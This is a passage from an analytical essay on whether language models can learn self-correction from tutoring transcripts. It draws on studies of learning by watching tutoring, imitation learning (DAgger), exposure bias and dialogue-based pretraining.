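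Two studies of other outcomes suggest different conclusions. *Using DNA From Mothers and Children to Study Parental Investment* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2019) compared genetic data from 860 British mothers and their children with observations of parenting at home. Accounting for genes only slightly reduced the association between parenting and how far the children went in education. Mothers' genes were also related to children's attainment through cognitively stimulating parenting, even after accounting for the genes the children had inherited.

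*Triangulating evidence for genetic and environmental components of associations between parental behaviours* (2026) compared Norwegian families related through twins and siblings with American adoptive families, in which parents and children are not genetically related. Shared genes explained the association between positive parenting and child aggression in the Norwegian families, and the association was not significant in the adoptive families. The researchers also found that children influenced how consistently their parents disciplined them. Neither study measured scaffolding or executive function. Together they suggest that genetic confounding can be minor for one outcome and decisive for another, so researchers would have to test for it directly in scaffolding.

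### How much a language model misses

If contingent help adds little for children, a language model loses less by going without it in pretraining. Wood accepted that highly contingent tutoring is rare in everyday life, but he gave a general reason to expect that children can manage without it. He said that if he were designing a species that had to survive through collaboration, he would not make it "so brittle" that it could learn only with nearly optimal help. Children everywhere learn to count, get dressed and wait their turn from adults who repeat themselves, interrupt and explain too much.

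Those adults still respond to the child, if clumsily. A father who says "no, the big one" for the third time is breaking the contingent shift rule, but he is reacting to the block in his daughter's hand. If she puts the big one on top of the small one, the tower may fall no matter what he says. Pretraining provides neither adjusted help nor the more basic experience of acting and having something happen as a result. The replication tested only the adjustment, since all 285 children had a tutor and then worked on the puzzle themselves. It had no untaught group, so it couldn't measure how much any of the four methods added.

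The replication also tested the children on only one puzzle, soon after the lesson. Contingent help might do little for a child's pyramid-building that day but still teach the child to stop and check after thousands of occasions. The parenting studies fit this possibility but cannot establish it. A better test would train a random half of a large group of parents in contingent help, follow the families for several years, and record how often the children caught their own mistakes without a prompt. Such training seems feasible, since the Dutch course made teachers' help substantially more contingent within about eight weeks.

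Even that experiment would compare children who had all received help of some kind. A model reading tutoring transcripts is more like a child who sits beside Ana and hears everything the tutor says to her but does none of the work.

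## What people learn by watching someone else being tutored

Psychologists have put students in nearly the same position as a language model reading tutoring dialogues by showing them films of other students being tutored. In the best-known experiment, some viewers learned nearly as much physics as the tutored students, while others did little better than students who only read a text. Much of the difference seems to come from what the viewers did as they watched.

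### Watching in pairs and alone

Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008), in *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively*, compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. An experienced instructor tutored ten students individually on three mechanics problems, and the researchers filmed every session. Ten pairs of students each watched one of the films while trying to solve the same problems together. Another ten pairs worked on the problems with a text instead of a film. The remaining students worked alone, with either a film or a text. Two years earlier, Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, had reported the average scores for deep knowledge, adjusted for what the students knew beforehand:

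| How the students learned | Score |
|---|---|
| With a tutor | 62.1% |
| Watching a film of tutoring, in pairs | 59.5% |
| Working in pairs with a text | 50.9% |
| Watching a film of tutoring, alone | 43.5% |
| Studying a text alone | 41.1% |

The tutored students and the pairs who watched a film did not differ significantly, and both did significantly better than the other three groups. With only ten tutored students, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for tutoring. The film pairs scored 16 points higher than people who watched the same kind of film alone. Having a partner can't fully explain their high scores, because they also scored almost nine points higher than the pairs with a text.

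Chi and her colleagues explain these results with the active observing hypothesis, that people learn from someone else's lesson when they work on the material as they watch, for example by explaining it, discussing it or solving the problems themselves. To test this, Chi and Roy divided the lone viewers by how often they did things like operating the videotape or writing on the blackboard. The more active viewers scored 54.2% and the less active ones 37.7%. The overall average of 43.5% implies that only about a third of them counted as active. Because the students chose how much to do, the active ones may have already been more motivated or better at studying.

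Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, avoided that problem by assigning students to pairs at random. They taught 65 eighth-graders about diffusion, the process by which a drop of dye spreads through water. Students who watched in pairs achieved 21% of their possible improvement, against 5.5% for those who watched alone. But on questions that went well beyond the video, the students improved by only about 2%. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which pairs did no better than lone viewers, which they attribute to the pairs interacting very little.

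If the learner's own activity matters this much, the tutor's adjustments may matter less than teachers have assumed, which would fit the failed replication of the pyramid experiment. Chi's group tested this directly in 2001 by telling tutors not to explain or give feedback, and to use only general prompts such as "What were you thinking there?" Their students learned as much as students who received ordinary tutoring. The experiment removed the help fitted to the learner, but students still had to produce the answers and explanations themselves.

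### What the pupil on the screen adds

Filmed tutoring sessions and lectures both contain explanations, so Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014), in *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, ran two studies to test whether the pupil's presence affects how much observers learn. In the first, 10 of the 50 undergraduates learned about diffusion from a tutor. Another 20 watched the tutoring in pairs, and the other 20, also in pairs, watched the same tutors lecture on the same material. Those who watched the tutoring learned about as much as the tutored students and more than those who watched the lectures.

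The second study, with 40 younger students, replicated neither result. Those who watched tutoring learned less than the tutored students and no more than those who watched a lecture. They also said little to each other as they watched. The researchers suggest this held back their learning, which is plausible, but the study was not designed to test this.

Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, went back to the recordings of the undergraduates and concentrated on 11 test questions about situations unlike those in the lesson. On these, the tutored students improved by 1.07 standard deviations and the viewers of tutoring by 1.08. The lecture viewers' improvement of 0.36 was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups of viewers only just reached significance. Its test statistic implies an effect of about 0.65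 standard deviations, although the article prints 0.07, apparently by mistake. The calculation also treats the 40 viewers as independent, although they watched and talked in pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The researchers then looked for the cause by counting the tutors' questions, feedback and gestures, the pupils' mistakes and several other features of the videos. None was significantly related to how much the viewers learned. This is weak evidence that the content didn't matter, because most of these comparisons involved only ten pairs, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant.

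The viewers' own behavior differed more clearly. Those who watched tutoring averaged 45 comments each about the subject, against 28 for those who watched a lecture. Both groups had a workbook of 22 questions to answer as they watched. The tutoring viewers worked out about 17 of the answers themselves and copied the rest from the screen, while the lecture viewers worked out 11. Across all 20 pairs, those who made more comments tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.50).

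The pupil's mistakes may have prompted some of this activity. Viewers referred to the pupil's words more than twice as often as to the tutor's. They also commented more on problems in which the pupil said something wrong (8.4 comments against 5.3). Hard problems could have caused both the mistakes and the extra talk, but viewers also commented more just after a mistake than just before it. Chi and colleagues suggest that seeing someone struggle makes viewers try harder. They cite a 1987 experiment by Schunk, Hanson and Cox in which children learned subtraction better from a video of a struggling pupil than from one of a pupil who had mastered it. By that standard, Ana's lesson, with its 715 and its crossed-out 713, would make a better video than a lesson with a pupil who had already mastered the material.

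Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020), in *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, found that examples of someone failing at a mathematics problem prepared students for a later lesson, but students who watched the whole attempt were no better prepared than students who saw only the failed result.

### Picking up ways of learning

Most of these tests measured knowledge of physics or diffusion, but a few findings concern how people go about learning, which is closer to self-regulation. When the pupil on the screen asked more questions during a problem, the viewers asked each other more questions too (a correlation of 0.30 across 70 problems). Chi and colleagues think the viewers may have been imitating the pupil. They cite earlier experiments in which students learned to ask questions by watching an animated character ask them, and to collaborate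 by watching other people collaborate. *Learning vicariously in a distributed environment* argues that students learn how to discuss academic material partly by watching others learn.

A confusing problem would make both pupils and viewers ask more questions, so the correlation doesn't establish imitation. Even if the viewers were imitating, they may have picked up the habit of asking without getting any better at noticing when they needed to ask. Dev, who writes "let me check" under every sum, has picked up a habit of this kind. To distinguish the habit from the skill, researchers would have to check whether viewers asked questions when they had misunderstood something, not just count the questions.

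### Confidence without skill

Watching can also make people overestimate what they have learned. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people, most of which compared watching a short clip once with watching it 20 times. In three of them, participants predicted how well they would do at a task, and either they or others who had watched the same clip then tried it:

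| Task | Prediction after 1 viewing | Prediction after 20 | Result after 1 viewing | Result after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (judges' rating, 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls | 56% | 68% | 48% | 49% |

Extra viewings raised the predictions each time but made no significant difference to performance. In the maze experiment, the researchers told everyone to watch without practicing the movements, and about nine in ten said they had complied. These people were as close to passive observers as any in this research. *False confidence* (Manis, 2023) describes a later study in which a simple video made people more confident that they could land a plane.

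Another of the experiments suggests that explaining may not be enough. After watching a juggler 20 times, some participants wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how he did it. Their estimate of how much they had learned stayed at about 2.7 on a seven-point scale. Others held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them, and their estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.2. Kardas and O'Brien conclude that viewers can follow the steps but don't take account of how the steps feel to perform. The experiment measured confidence, not juggling, so it doesn't show that explaining fails to teach, only that people can describe a skill in detail without discovering that they lack it.

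There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to reading transcripts. The tasks mostly depended on physical coordination, so viewers could miss how the movements felt, which is not a problem when reading a written sum. The clips showed only successes, so viewers never saw anyone correct a mistake. The effect on confidence did not extend to text. In an experiment on pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, participants who had a minute to read the instructions were hardly more confident than those who had five seconds. Comparing 20 viewings with one also does not show how much people learned from the first.

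### What carries over to a reader of transcripts

The tutoring experiments suggest that people can benefit from help given to someone else. The undergraduates who watched in pairs learned difficult material from feedback meant for the person being tutored, at least when they had something to do. If a language model learns arithmetic or physics from other people's lessons, it is doing something people can also do.

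Saying that watching could produce self-regulation goes a step further, because the viewers already had it. A student who rewinds the tape has probably noticed that she missed something and decided to do something about it, which is monitoring followed by control. Two students who stop to argue over an answer are checking each other's work. Active observing therefore depends partly on the ability that a model would have to get from its reading. These students had also spent years in classrooms getting responses from teachers to their own mistakes, and a model at the start of pretraining has no such history.

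The successful viewers also worked on the material themselves. The pairs in the physics experiment tried to solve the problems, and the undergraduates learning about diffusion wrote answers in a workbook. In *Learning from Problem Solving while Observing Worked Examples*, Craig, Gadgil and colleagues report a classroom study of 64 physics students at the US Naval Academy. They found no immediate difference between pairs who watched tutoring and students who watched an expert solve problems, but the pairs who watched tutoring did better on later homework. All the students solved problems as they watched, using tutoring software that gave hints and feedback on whether they were right. The study therefore shows that a film of tutoring can improve practice with feedback, but it didn't test whether the film can replace that practice.

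An experiment closer to the question would show children many recordings of pupils catching their own mistakes, without giving the children any sums to do themselves. A control group could watch pupils who made no mistakes. The researchers would then give both groups unfamiliar sums and compare how often the children changed wrong answers and right ones. If the first group did better, that would be good evidence that observation alone can strengthen self-regulation, though these children would already have some of it at the start.

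### Is predicting the next token active?

A model in pretraining is similar to a student who reads the transcript of Ana's lesson with a card over the page, guessing each word before uncovering it. Whether this is more like the pairs discussing a film or the people told to sit and watch depends on what counts as activity.

Chi's later ICAP theory divides learners' behavior into four modes. Learners are passive when they only pay attention, and active when they handle the material without adding to it, as in copying a solution. They are constructive when they produce something that goes beyond the material, and interactive when they build on a partner's ideas. The activity that helped the viewers of tutoring was mostly constructive and interactive.

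Guessing a hidden word looks constructive, since the guess has to come before the answer, but how much work it takes depends on the word. When Ana first says 85, nobody in the transcript has given the answer yet, so a reader who can add has a much better chance of guessing it. If the tutor then repeats "85", copying is enough. The workbooks contained the same mixture of worked-out and copied answers. Some of the harder guesses also involve checking. A reader who can tell that 713 is too large for 56 plus 27 will be less surprised when Ana crosses it out. So prediction can reward a model for detecting errors, though only in someone else's work.

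The model outputs only a list of probabilities as it reads, but this doesn't show that it is learning passively. In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) argue that outward behavior is a poor guide to what learners are doing mentally. A student who watches a video while looking out for one crucial event may be thinking hard, yet she looks the same as a student who is daydreaming. Another may copy everything from the board and understand none of it. For the same reason, producing a guess doesn't prove that a learner has thought about the problem. Thurn and colleagues recommend testing what learners have understood, and this advice applies to models too.

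The argument against calling prediction active is that the guesses don't become part of the transcript, whether they come from the reader with the card or a model in pretraining. The students with workbooks wrote down their own answers, saw the film or a partner contradict them, and could go back and change them. The reader can't do this, so she never has to deal with the consequences of her own mistakes. A model also can't control how training takes it through the text, so it can't stop at a confusing step, write out some working or ask what the tutor meant.

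A training procedure closer to active observing would hide the tutor's reply until the model had written and explained its own answer, then train the model on the comparison. Unlike ordinary pretraining, this would have the model practice on its own attempts. Ordinary prediction requires more of a learner than the passive viewing in the maze experiment, and it may well be active enough to teach arithmetic. But it leaves out the part of active observing that most resembles self-regulation, in which the students noticed their own confusion and did something about it.

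## The argument that reading transcripts can be enough

Predicting a lesson doesn't let a model act on its own confusion, but a defender of reading can reply that the lesson already contains a procedure for catching mistakes. If the model learns that procedure, it may not matter that the mistakes were someone else's. The reply can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tutoring transcripts record a policy for noticing and repairing errors, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.
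2. A model that predicts transcripts well must learn this policy.
3. The model learns both the pupil's part and the tutor's, because it has to predict both.
4. When the model writes, its own text takes the pupil's place.
5. So the model can tutor itself.

For the argument to establish self-regulation, the model has to correct its own mistakes without being cued, not just write a dialogue between two characters.

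### What tutoring transcripts contain

For *MATHDIAL*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) collected 2,861 tutoring conversations about school mathematics problems. The tutors were 91 people with teaching experience, but an OpenAI language model played the pupil. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from ChatGPT and gave the simulated pupil the most common wrong answer to defend.

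The teachers labelled each reply before writing it. Replies that focused the pupil on the next step, such as "So what should you do next?", made up 37%. Others probed the pupil's thinking ("Are you sure you need to add here?") or kept the conversation going. Teachers least often told the pupil the method or the answer, though they did so more as a conversation went on and the pupil got stuck. They reported clearing up the confusion in almost 89% of conversations, usually by asking questions.

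These transcripts show how to repair an error much better than they show how to notice one. Every conversation starts from a wrong solution, and the teachers could see the correct one, so they never had to decide whether the pupil had gone wrong. A model trained only on these transcripts could learn to object to every first answer, and would then be no better than Carla, who changes right and wrong answers equally often. Macina and colleagues also acknowledge that their set of teaching moves leaves out metacognitive support, which is help with monitoring one's own thinking.

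The teachers' answer sheet may help the argument, though, because a reader of the transcript can't see it and has to work out what is wrong to predict exactly what the teacher will object to. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) tested a simple version of this idea. A small neural network read stories in which, for example, Mary went to the hallway and then to the kitchen. It also read someone's answer to the question "Where is Mary?" and had to predict the teacher's reply, such as "No, the answer is kitchen." The network only observed the answers, which came from a fixed policy that was right between 1% and 50% of the time. In some conditions it learned to answer such questions correctly without any reward.

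The result shows that predicting corrections can teach a system the right answers. However, Weston designed the network to score all the possible answers before it took in the recorded one, and a language model has no such step built in. The network also learned only to answer where Mary was, not to check its own answers.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The best evidence that a predictor can learn a policy, and not just facts, comes from *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023). If D and E rise and fall together, an observer usually can't tell whether D affects E or something else affects both, but someone who can set D can find out by watching what happens to E. The researchers asked whether an agent could learn to run such experiments purely from records of an expert running them.

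Suppose a system has n variables, and write do(X = x) for the action of setting X to the value x. The expert's record has two phases:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x*),

where the last action is the one that best achieves some goal. The first phase is the same routine in every system, so an imitator can repeat it in a system it has never seen. Once it has done so, it has all the information the expert would have had. It must then use the results to choose the final action, and nothing in principle stops it from learning to do that from examples.

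This argument depends on the expert having no private information. The expert learns how the system works through experiments, and those experiments appear in the record. A teacher with an answer sheet does have private information, so the record includes the teacher's objection to an answer but omits the comparison with the sheet that led to it.

In the main experiment, each system had five variables, A to E, with new connections between them every time. The agent had five moves in which to set each variable and see the effects. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test systems, so an agent that had only memorized which variables affect which would fail.

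The agent earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to several shortcuts, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

Explanations made a large difference in a second set of tasks. Objects differed in color, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these properties, without being told which. It could first use a "magic wand" to change objects and see which choices earned rewards. Agents learned to do this more readily when they were also trained to predict explanations, such as that an object was correct because its shape was unique. In another version, the rewarded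 object was unique in all three properties, so the examples alone couldn't show which one counted. Agents then chose objects by whichever property the explanations had mentioned.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could extend the strategy to the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. So a model trained only to predict text can pick up an experimental strategy and apply it to a new case. The examples still showed what kind of activity was needed, so this is closer to cued correction than to uncued correction.

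Tutors' explanations may therefore be more useful to a reader than correct solutions alone. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports related evidence that, after a mistake, telling a model what was wrong shifted its predictions towards the language of self-correction, while showing it the correct solution did not. But the model was given this information in its context, so the result doesn't show what training on such explanations would do.

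Lampinen and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that can act when they meet a new system, because watching that system is not enough. They also note that their systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few actions. They expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training, partly because an imitator that makes a small error can drift into situations the expert never faced.

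The result still suggests how reading could lead to self-regulation. Suppose a pupil estimates every sum after doing it, compares the estimate with the answer, and changes the answer only when they disagree. This pupil doesn't need to sense that something is wrong before checking. The estimate is a routine experiment, like setting each variable in turn, and the pupil uses the outcome to decide whether to change the answer. A model that learned this routine from transcripts would change more wrong answers than right ones, provided its estimates were reliable.

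The comparison is weaker when a model estimates a sum, because the model writes the estimate itself and has to treat its own words as evidence. When Lampinen's agent set D, a separate system determined what happened to E. The analogy is closer for a model that can run a program or use a calculator. The expert in these records also behaved almost perfectly, so the agent saw how to investigate a system but not how to recover from a mistake.

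### Playing the pupil and the tutor

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how well models learn the two parts. The researchers used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and real middle-school pupils. They asked models to write the pupil's next message and compared it with what the pupil had written.

When the real pupil had made a mistake, OpenAI models told to act like a pupil made the same mistake only about 1% to 3% of the time. They mostly gave correct answers. Smaller models fine-tuned on the chats did somewhat better, at 5% to 8%. Even GPT-4.1, given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation, reached only 19%. But the fine-tuned models were much better at predicting what kind of message would come next, and they wrote more like children, though even more briefly. The best of them averaged 2.3 words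 per message, compared with 4.1 for the real pupils.

This test is hard because a pupil can go wrong in many ways and no predictor could always guess which. The researchers don't know what score a perfect predictor would get. A model also doesn't need to reproduce a child's mistakes to correct its own. But the result weakens the claim that a good predictor *must* learn the policy. Most of a transcript is easier to predict, such as "yes" and "ok", so a model can do fairly well overall and still do badly at the few points where someone makes or catches an error.

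Macina and colleagues fine-tuned small models on their conversations to play the tutor. Human judges rated 89% of one model's replies as correct, against 43% for the version of ChatGPT available at the time. The researchers then had the models tutor a simulated pupil. With the fine-tuned model, the pupil reached the right answer within five turns in 30% of conversations, compared with 25% for a program that only asked "What is the next step?" After ten turns, the figures were 39% and 25%, but the human teachers had reached 82%. These models are tiny by current standards, and a modern one would surely tutor better. These results show why judges' ratings of a tutor's replies can't replace a test of whether those replies help the pupil.

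The fine-tuned tutors also had the correct solution in their input, which improved their replies more than any other information they received. A model that tutors itself on a new problem doesn't have that solution.

### Pretraining on dialogues

None of these experiments changed a model's pretraining data, but Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) did in *MIND*. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, to rewrite passages from mathematical web pages as dialogues in seven styles. They then took a 7-billion-parameter base model, already trained on 700 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining on another 50 billion. About two-thirds of the new text was mathematical, either in its original form or as dialogues. Either way, the amount of mathematical text and the rest of the mixture were the same.

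The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. All these runs started from the same 4-billion-token sample of web pages.

| Mathematical text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Rephrased, but not as dialogue | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Two professors | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Layman and know-all | 17.7 | 5.5 |
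| Interview | 20.9 | 5.9 |
| Two students | 21.3 | 6.2 |
| Teacher and student | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| Debate | 24.0 | 6.1 |
| Problem solving | 24.7 | 6.2 |
| All seven dialogue styles | 26.4 | 7.2 |

Dialogues between two students also beat the original pages when the researchers used the whole 14.7-billion-token collection, by 27.3% to 20.5% on GSM8K and 8.2% to 7.2% on MATH. The advantage was smaller than with the 4-billion-token sample, which may partly reflect repetition in the sample experiment. There, the model must have trained on the original pages about eight times to reach its quota, while the seven dialogue styles together supplied enough text to avoid repeats.

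Akter and colleagues attribute the two professors' failure to the lack of a knowledge gap between them. Experts assume the other person already understands, so they explain little, and these dialogues stayed closest to the wording of the original pages. The idea fits the theory of scaffolding, in which one person knows more than the other, but the rest of the table supports it only weakly. The layman and the know-all had the largest gap but came second to last among the dialogues on GSM8K. Debate and problem solving did best, though neither had an obvious expert. The researchers say these speakers had an "implicit" gap because they were working out the answer together. That may be true, but if both a large gap and no obvious gap count as a gap, the hypothesis is hard to test, and nobody varied the gap while keeping the amount of explanation the same.

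A bigger problem for interpreting the gains is that Llama, which wrote the dialogues, may have added steps and explanations that were missing from the original pages. The smaller model's gains could have come from this added mathematics rather than from the dialogue format. Rephrasing by Llama gave no gain on GSM8K, so a strong model's prose is not enough by itself. But the rephrased text, unlike the dialogues, was limited to the information on the page. A fairer control would have Llama add the same explanations in a single voice.

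Akter and colleagues tried to address this by having a weaker model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, write the problem-solving dialogues. The GSM8K score fell only from 24.7% to 22.4%. This shows that the gain doesn't require a very large writer, but the 8B model was itself post-trained and probably much better at mathematics than a model that scored 13%. The researchers accept that all such data involve some distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. This also matters for self-regulation, because any habit of checking in the dialogues might come from the writer's post-training too.

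Even without that problem, the scores wouldn't show self-regulation. A model can double its score by making fewer mistakes, without catching any. GSM8K scores only the final answer, so a model that writes 83 straight away gets the same score as one that writes 713, notices the mistake and changes it to 83.

### When the model takes the pupil's place

The premise that the model's own text takes the pupil's place is true in one respect. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish static dialogues, whose later turns are fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the next turn depends on what the model wrote. Pretraining transcripts are static, but when the model writes, each word it produces becomes part of the text it responds to, as Ana's 715 did for her tutor. The model's mistakes may also resemble a pupil's. Teachers in Macina's project judged most of ChatGPT's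 wrong solutions plausible for a sixth-grader.

But in a transcript, the tutor speaks after the pupil. An ordinary answer has no second speaker, and in most written solutions each sentence builds on the one before. A model that predicts text well will learn both patterns, so it may object to 715 when a tutor speaks next and continue from 715 when the same writer does. The argument works only if the model carries the tutor's checking over into text where no tutor is expected. Training it to predict transcripts doesn't guarantee this, and training it to predict uncorrected solutions may work against it.

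Colas and colleagues proposed agents that internalize a tutor's guidance by learning to generate it themselves, and they argue that this makes an agent independent. Their examples include agents that describe their own behavior, plan, explain and invent goals. An agent may benefit by using the generated words as instructions to itself, or learning to produce them may improve its internal representations even if it never writes them out. The second possibility is more promising for pretraining because it doesn't need a place for the tutor in the text. However, Colas and colleagues warn that "mere exposure to culture might not be sufficient" for autonomous social learning.

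Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested something close to this proposal at Google DeepMind. A student model attempted problems, and a teacher model with access to the solutions commented on its mistakes without revealing the answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the student to use the comments, and also trained it to predict them without seeing the solutions. Afterwards, the student could criticize and revise its own attempts without a teacher, and it did better this way than with help from a teacher that had the solutions.

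That result strongly supports the idea that learning to produce a tutor's words can replace the tutor. But the student was itself being tutored, since the comments were about its own attempts, and it was also rewarded for right answers. The test procedure called for criticism after each attempt, so the student was prompted to correct itself. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, better isolated the effect of explanation. They trained a small model only to predict its own explanations of how its attempts at programming tasks had gone, not the attempts themselves. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. Learning to describe attempts can therefore improve a model's performance, at least when the attempts are its own.

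Critiques of someone else's work are closer to what a model reads in transcripts. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o of answers collected mainly from educational websites. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so a model couldn't predict the critiques by always objecting. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved its average score on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training the same model to imitate GPT-4o's own answers raised the average only to 50.4%.

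Wang and colleagues then had their models criticize and revise their own answers. The models consistently did worse than when they answered directly, because they missed errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. The researchers blame part of the decline on the more random sampling they used to avoid repetitive revisions. Still, after learning from thousands of examples of someone distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the models were much better at mathematics but not reliable judges of their own work.

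## Help fitted to the learner's errors versus recorded demonstrations

The critiques in that experiment were all about someone else's answers. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations, have a general argument for why this should matter. An expert's record covers only the situations the expert gets into. A learner who has studied it will sooner or later make a mistake the expert never made, and will then face a situation the record doesn't cover. For example, someone who learned to drive from films of careful drivers would never have seen the view from a car that had drifted off the road.

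### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this argument. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs something between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

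J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

A learner that disagrees with the expert 1% of the time (ε = 0.01) could fail at up to 25 more steps than the expert in a 50-step task (T = 50), or half of the total.

That requires an unlucky arrangement of errors. An average error of 1% over 50 steps adds up to 0.5. If all of it falls on the first step, a learner that can't recover has an even chance of losing all 50 steps, which is an average loss of 25. Errors spread evenly over the task do less damage. A learner that has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can't recover loses about 11 steps on average. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for a sequence-prediction problem, which works out at 9.4 mistakes. The result is the same if a second slip can cancel the first. Even these milder cases are far worse than the 0.5 mistakes expected from 50 separate predictions.

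The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to ask the expert about the learner's own situations. Their procedure, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner to imitate the record.
2. Let the learner do the task, and note every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
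4. Train a new learner on all the data so far, then go back to step 2. At the end, keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that it gets into by itself. The bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in our example is at most 0.5. If u is 5, it is at most 2.5. But if one wrong step can ruin the whole task, u is 50 and the limit is 25 again, because advice can't help a driver who has already gone over a cliff.

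Comparing 25 with 0.5 is a little unfair, since ε means something different in each bound. The learner's own situations may be more varied and harder to learn than the expert's, so its error rate there may be above 1%. Both figures are also worst cases, and many learners will do much better. DAgger assumes that the expert can answer questions about any situation, and its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Still, it outperformed earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

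### Exposure bias in language models

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the step is the next token. Pretraining teaches the model to continue recorded text, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, compressed small models by storing each weight in fewer than three bits, which saves memory but slightly disturbs every prediction. They then trained the compressed models to match the uncompressed ones on a fixed collection of text. The table shows how much of the uncompressed models' performance this restored, averaged over three models at two levels of compression.

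| Test | Average length of an uncompressed model's answer | Performance restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sets of short questions | no writing needed | 86% |
| Simple Python programs (MBPP) | about 130 tokens | 59% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | about 130 tokens | 56% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | about 410 tokens | 27% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC23) | about 3,200 tokens | 16% |

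The tests with longer answers are also harder, so the table alone can't show that mistakes were compounding. The way the answers failed is better evidence. One compressed model started its MATH-500 answers normally, but 70% of them ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 12% for the uncompressed version.

Chen and colleagues then trained this model on its own answers, with an uncompressed model scoring them. The share of answers that ended in a loop fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed version's 27.2%. Across their models, training for the same number of extra steps on fixed text helped much less. But the new training also rewarded correct final answers, so the scoring may not account for all of the improvement.

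### Corrections meant for another learner

A tutoring transcript differs from a pure expert demonstration because the tutor responds to situations the learner got into. Ana's lesson therefore resembles a round of DAgger with Ana as the learner, and its transcript gives a model corrective data that was collected for Ana rather than for the model.

This is still better than a textbook solution, which would never contain 715 and so couldn't show what to do about it. But in DAgger, the learner imitates only the expert's advice, and its own mistake is just part of the situation the advice responds to. Pretraining, by contrast, makes both Ana's 715 and the tutor's reply more probable.

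The other difference is whose mistakes the data contain, and a small extension of the second bound shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model reproduces the tutor's responses with an error rate of ε across the situations in the transcripts, and no situation is more than c times as common in the model's own work as in the transcripts. The model's error rate in its own work is then at most cε, and the extra cost is at most ucTε. With u = 1 and the same figures as before, the limit is 0.5 if the pupils' situations match the model's exactly (c = 1), 2 if c is 4, and back to 25 if c is 50. If the model makes a kind of mistake that no pupil makes, c is infinite and the bound no longer limits the extra cost.

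Long texts almost never recur word for word, so "situation" here has to mean a type of case that the model handles in the same way, such as a forgotten carry. The calculation doesn't show how far a model groups mistakes like this, so that would have to be tested.

Other people's corrections should therefore be good enough when the model goes wrong as pupils do. School arithmetic looks promising, since ChatGPT's mistakes in Macina's project mostly resembled a pupil's. A model repeating the same eight words, however, is in a situation no tutor has had to deal with. Such corrections should also be good enough when the remedy doesn't depend on the mistake. "Estimate the answer and compare" works for a forgotten carry, a misread digit or a slip of the pen, but "the 1 in that 15 is a ten" works only for the forgotten carry. A model is thus more likely to learn general checks from transcripts than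 specific repairs.

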